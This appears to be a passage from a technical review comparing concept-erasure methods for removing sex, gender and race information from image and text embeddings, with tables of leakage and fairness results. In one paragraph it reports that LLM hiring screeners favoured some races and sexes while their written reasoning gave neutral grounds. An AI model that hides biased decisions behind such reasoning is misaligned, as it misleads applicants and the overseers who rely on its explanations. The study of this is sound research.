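The methods rank similarly on text and images. LEACE has the most leakage, as expected, since it removes only linear information. Obliviator often erases CelebA attributes completely but damages the controls more, while MANCE++ achieves similar leakage with less damage.

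The text results for MANCE++ may overstate how much gender information it removed. With a limit of five points, it brought the gender probe to chance for 12 of the 13 language models, while Obliviator did so for none. But occupation accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on average, and nurses in the biographies are mostly women and surgeons mostly men, so a probe that can still recognise the occupation should be able to guess gender better than chance. For most of the models, the gender probe's accuracy was almost exactly the share of the more common gender, which is what a probe scores if it predicts that gender for everyone. The probe trained for at most 200 steps and stopped early if it wasn't improving, so it may have failed to learn the gender information that remained.

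The researchers also picked each method's best round by its test results. This favours methods with many rounds over LEACE, which has only one.

They tested whether following the manifold matters by letting embeddings move in any direction. This version left 6 to 10 points of leakage on text, and they attribute the difference to the manifold constraint. However, it also dropped the limit on how far an embedding can move, and used λ = 29.31 for every embedding. An embedding with a component of length 1 along the chosen direction would move a distance of 29, however close its neighbours were. So the comparison doesn't show which of the two changes caused the difference.

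### Sex in faces and gender in biographies

For CelebA's "male" attribute, LEACE left 37.3 points of leakage, a result that the averages obscure. About 58% of the pictures show women, so the probe must still have been right about 95% of the time.

MANCE++ and Obliviator both reduced this leakage to zero when the controls were unrelated attributes like narrow eyes and straight hair. The most correlated controls were lipstick, heavy makeup, having no beard, attractiveness and stubble. With these, MANCE++ still left 37.3 points of leakage under both the three-point and five-point limits, and no Obliviator edit met either limit.

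Much of this leakage is unavoidable. The correlation between "male" and "wearing lipstick" has a magnitude of 0.80. If half of the faces were male and half wore lipstick, someone who knew only whether a person wore lipstick could guess the person's sex with 90% accuracy, so an eraser can't hide sex while fully preserving information about lipstick.

The natural comparison for faces is biographies, where the gender probe was 20.4 points above chance on average after LEACE. This is only weak evidence that text is easier to clean than images. The 13 language models ranged from 0 to 35 points, and the figure for faces comes from a single encoder, so a difference between text and images would have to be large to stand out from the variation among models. The face probe also had 1,200 training examples, compared with 7,200 for the text probe.

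### Why small leakage and a high AUC can both be right

LEACE left an average of only 4 to 7 points of leakage on CelebA, depending on the controls and the limit. But in the 85-pair CelebA study by He and colleagues, attackers reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90 after LEACE, with 0.90 for the same version of CLIP. The two results look so different for three main reasons.

The first is the measure. AUC measures ranking, so it doesn't depend on how common the attribute is, whereas the gain in accuracy over a constant guess depends heavily on it. Suppose that the probe's scores for people with and without the attribute follow bell curves of equal width, and that the AUC is 0.90. If half the people have the attribute, the best threshold beats a constant guess by 32 percentage points. If only 5% have it, the best threshold gains just 0.6 points, because guessing "no" for everyone is already right 95%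 of the time.

Many CelebA attributes are rare. After LEACE, leakage was within half a point of zero for 16 of the 40 attributes. Five attributes (lipstick, "male", smiling, heavy makeup and high cheekbones) accounted for 60% of the total leakage. He and colleagues left out attributes present in fewer than 5% of the pictures.

Sample size can also affect the measured leakage. He and colleagues trained their attackers on roughly 23,000 pictures, about 20 times as many as the probes in *MANCE* used. With 1,200 pictures and 768 numbers per embedding, a neural network can easily miss a pattern it would find with more data. A small sample can also increase leakage, because the eraser's estimates of the group averages are less accurate. The *MANCE* tests used only 300 test pictures per attribute, so one picture changes the leakage by a third of a point.

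LEACE worked as designed in He and colleagues' study. On new pictures, linear attackers without the task label reached an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55. Almost all the information that remained was encoded nonlinearly.

### The same erasers judged by fairness

*KINDER* compares several erasers by the fairness of later decisions instead of by leakage. Its own method expands each embedding into a long list of cosines, computes each group's average in this larger space, and projects out the directions in which the averages differ. This applies the theorem about equal averages to nonlinear features. Optional steps also match how the features vary within each group.

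The paper criticises earlier erasers because their guarantees hold only for certain kinds of probes, but KINDER's guarantee has a similar limit. KINDER equalises the chosen averages, which makes the embedding independent of the attribute only if those averages capture every difference between the groups.

The table shows results for occupations in Bias in Bios, using BERT, and for CelebA, using I-JEPA, an image encoder that learns without captions. For biographies, the gap is the true-positive-rate gap between women and men. For CelebA, it is an average of four fairness measures, so only the changes within a column are comparable:

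| Edit | Biographies: accuracy | Gap by gender | CelebA: accuracy | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 16.2 | 91.1% | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| INLP | 80.7% | 14.9 | 85.7% | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| R-LACE | 79.8% | 14.8 | 91.8% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| LEACE | 80.7% | 14.5 | 90.0% | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| KINDER | 81.9% | 15.2 | 92.2% | 6.3 | 2.3 |

Most of the edits reduced the gap between women and men by 5% to 10% on both datasets. The exception was INLP, which halved the gap on CelebA but lowered accuracy by 5.4 points and tripled the gap between age groups. INLP also lowered accuracy on biographies when Ravfogel and colleagues removed 100 directions, so the number of directions probably matters more than the kind of data.

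KINDER raised accuracy on both datasets, which deleting information can't do by itself. On the biographies, a likely reason is that the cosines let a linear classifier learn curved boundaries. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the same cosines with nothing removed.

### Editing race and sex in a hiring model

The closest counterpart to debiasing CLIP is debiasing a language model that screens job applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several models the same CVs under names that suggest different races and sexes. An instruction not to discriminate had prevented bias in earlier, simpler tests, but it stopped working when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

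Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The bias wasn't visible in the models' written reasoning, which gave neutral grounds for the decisions.

For the open models, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal vectors at each layer:

1. Run the model on short artificial prompts about people of different races or sexes, and average its vectors over all token positions for each group.
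2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Scale the result to length 1 and call it u.
3. Compute b, the midpoint between the two group averages along u.
4. While the model reads a real application, set every vector's component along u to b.

In symbols, the last step replaces each vector v with

$$v'=v-(u\cdot v-b)\,u$$

This is very similar to SPD with one direction. The edit lowered the bias to below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3.

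The edit doesn't generally achieve linear guardedness, because dividing by the standard deviations makes u point in a different direction from the difference between the averages. For example, if the averages differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, then u points along (2, 1), and the averages still differ by (−0.2, 0.4) after the edit. A linear probe could use this difference to recover the attribute. So the decisions became much fairer, but the edit may not have hidden race or sex from a probe. Similarly, SFID reduced CLIP's gap between women and men without hiding sex.

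Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and listed a college instead, either a historically Black one such as Howard University or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models were biased here too, and using the race direction from the artificial prompts reduced the bias. The researchers acknowledge that a college can also suggest prestige or region. But the direction was fitted to race in quite different prompts, so its success here is good evidence that race was part of the cause.

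### One vector or many

Concept erasure can edit either a finished embedding or a model while it runs, and both are possible for images and for text. CLIP computes one embedding per picture, and the standard experiments on biographies likewise use a single BERT vector for each text. A language model computes a vector for each token at each layer, and a model like LLaVA similarly has hundreds of visual tokens for each picture.

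Editing a running model is harder, because later layers can recover the attribute. Karvonen and Marks point out that erasers like LEACE are mainly designed for one summary vector per text, and that labels for individual tokens are often unavailable.

Race in a job application applies to the whole document, so every token can have the document's label. Karvonen and Marks in effect use such labels to compute their averages. LEACE could use the same labels, and Sun and colleagues have adapted LEACE to visual tokens.

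### Labels from faces, pronouns and names

Many labels for text are indirect, like the perceived labels in image datasets, although they can seem more objective because a biography usually contains "he" or "she". The race label for tweets in DIAL records a dialect, and a label based on the name on a CV records what people tend to assume about that name. An eraser for text can therefore also remove something else, such as a style of writing.

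A more important difference is how easily researchers can change only the attribute. Replacing the name on a CV leaves the rest unchanged. Women and men then have identical qualifications by design, so the association between sex and the right decision (β in the earlier notation) is zero. This removes the conflict between overall and conditional guardedness, and the one between demographic parity and equalized odds.

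Changing only a person's sex or race is harder in a photograph than in text. Researchers have to generate matching pictures, and other details can change along with sex or race, as brightness did in Hausladen and colleagues' artificial faces. Text has a lesser version of this problem, because a name can also suggest a person's age or social class. Evidence about causes is still easier to get there.

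Natural datasets such as Bias in Bios and CelebA lack this advantage, whether they contain text or pictures.

### What uses the edited vector

CLIP labels a picture by comparing its embedding with fixed text embeddings, whereas a language model passes an edited vector through many more layers. For both, it matters more whether the component that uses the vector stays fixed or is retrained after the edit. Projections that remove the same directions can be interchangeable if that component is retrained, but Holstege and colleagues point out that they usually give different predictions if it stays fixed. This applies to both CLIP's text embeddings and the rest of a language model.

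The value an eraser substitutes for the deleted part matters more for language models than for CLIP's labels, because it passes through nonlinear layers that were trained on typical values. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the demographic directions to zero made some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers, so they used the midpoint instead.

Deleting a concept can enlarge other biases in language models too, as it does in CLIP under cosine similarity. Language models usually rescale their internal vectors before each layer, so a deletion that shortens a vector can give more weight to what remains. Whether this noticeably increases other biases in a hiring model is an open question.

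### Directions taken from words

Pairs of words or prompts can supply a direction for sex in a language model, as captions can in CLIP. Ravfogel and colleagues tested an early method of this kind on GloVe word embeddings. The method takes ten pairs such as "woman" and "man", finds the main directions in which the pairs differ, and removes those directions from the embeddings.

Removing up to ten such directions hardly affected a gender classifier. It also hardly changed the result of the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures, for example, how much closer mathematics words are to male names than art words are. Like the measure of association for CLIP, its score divides a difference in average similarity by a standard deviation:

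| Edit | Mathematics and art | Professions and family | Science and art |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Directions from word pairs | 1.56 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| INLP, one direction | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| R-LACE, one direction | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The erasers fitted to labelled words worked much better, just as labelled pictures worked better than captions in Gerych and colleagues' tests of CLIP.

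Unlike a language model, CLIP encodes captions and pictures separately, so the difference between the captions "man" and "woman" may not point in the same direction as the difference between photographs of men and women. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from the same layers they edited, and those directions carried over from short artificial prompts to real CVs. This is a difference of kind, but it applies only to methods that use captions. Image models with no text encoder, such as DINOv2 and I-JEPA, need labelled pictures to find the directions.

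### Purposes and tests

*LEACE* gives two reasons for erasing a concept, which are to make a model fairer and to find out whether the model uses the concept. Work on images mostly aims at fairness, while work on language models has both aims. This difference is a matter of custom, and image work can also be diagnostic. For instance, Yasser and colleagues recommend removing attention heads from CLIP to diagnose bias.

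A fall in accuracy is a drawback if the aim is to build a fairer classifier, but a finding if the aim is to understand the model. Understanding the model also requires keeping it fixed, because a retrained model might learn another way to do the task.

The difference in the usual tests is also a matter of convention. *KINDER* lists seven earlier erasers, including INLP, R-LACE and LEACE, as evaluated only on text classification, although R-LACE also had a small experiment with pixels. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also uses text, testing on biographies and tweets. On one of the tweet tasks, its method matched Obliviator's trade-off between race leakage and task accuracy without the task labels that Obliviator used. These tests don't depend on words, and *MANCE* shows that the same audit can be run on faces.

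Image papers more often report the skew of search results, but a language model that ranks job candidates would need the same measure.

Unlike text, a generated picture of a person usually has to show a sex, so image generators need a target for the mix of people they depict, which erasure alone doesn't provide.

| Part of the task | Images | Language | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the eraser edits | One embedding per picture, or many visual tokens | One embedding per text, or a vector per token and layer | Depends on the model, not on the data |
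| Source of the labels | Mostly how a person looks to an annotator | Pronouns, names or dialect | Degree |
| Changing only the attribute | Requires generated pictures, which may differ in other ways | Replacing a name leaves the other words unchanged | Degree, but large |
| What uses the edited vector | Fixed text embeddings, a retrained classifier or later layers | Later layers or a retrained classifier | Depends on the model |
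| Directions without labelled examples | Captions, through a separate encoder | Word pairs or prompts, through the same model | Kind, for methods that use captions |
| Usual purpose | Fairer labels and search results | Fairness, or learning what a model uses | Custom |
| Usual tests | Skew, gaps between groups, worst-group accuracy | Probe accuracy, true-positive-rate gaps | Custom |
| Leaving the attribute out of the output | Rarely possible in a generated picture of a person | Usually possible | Kind, for image generators |
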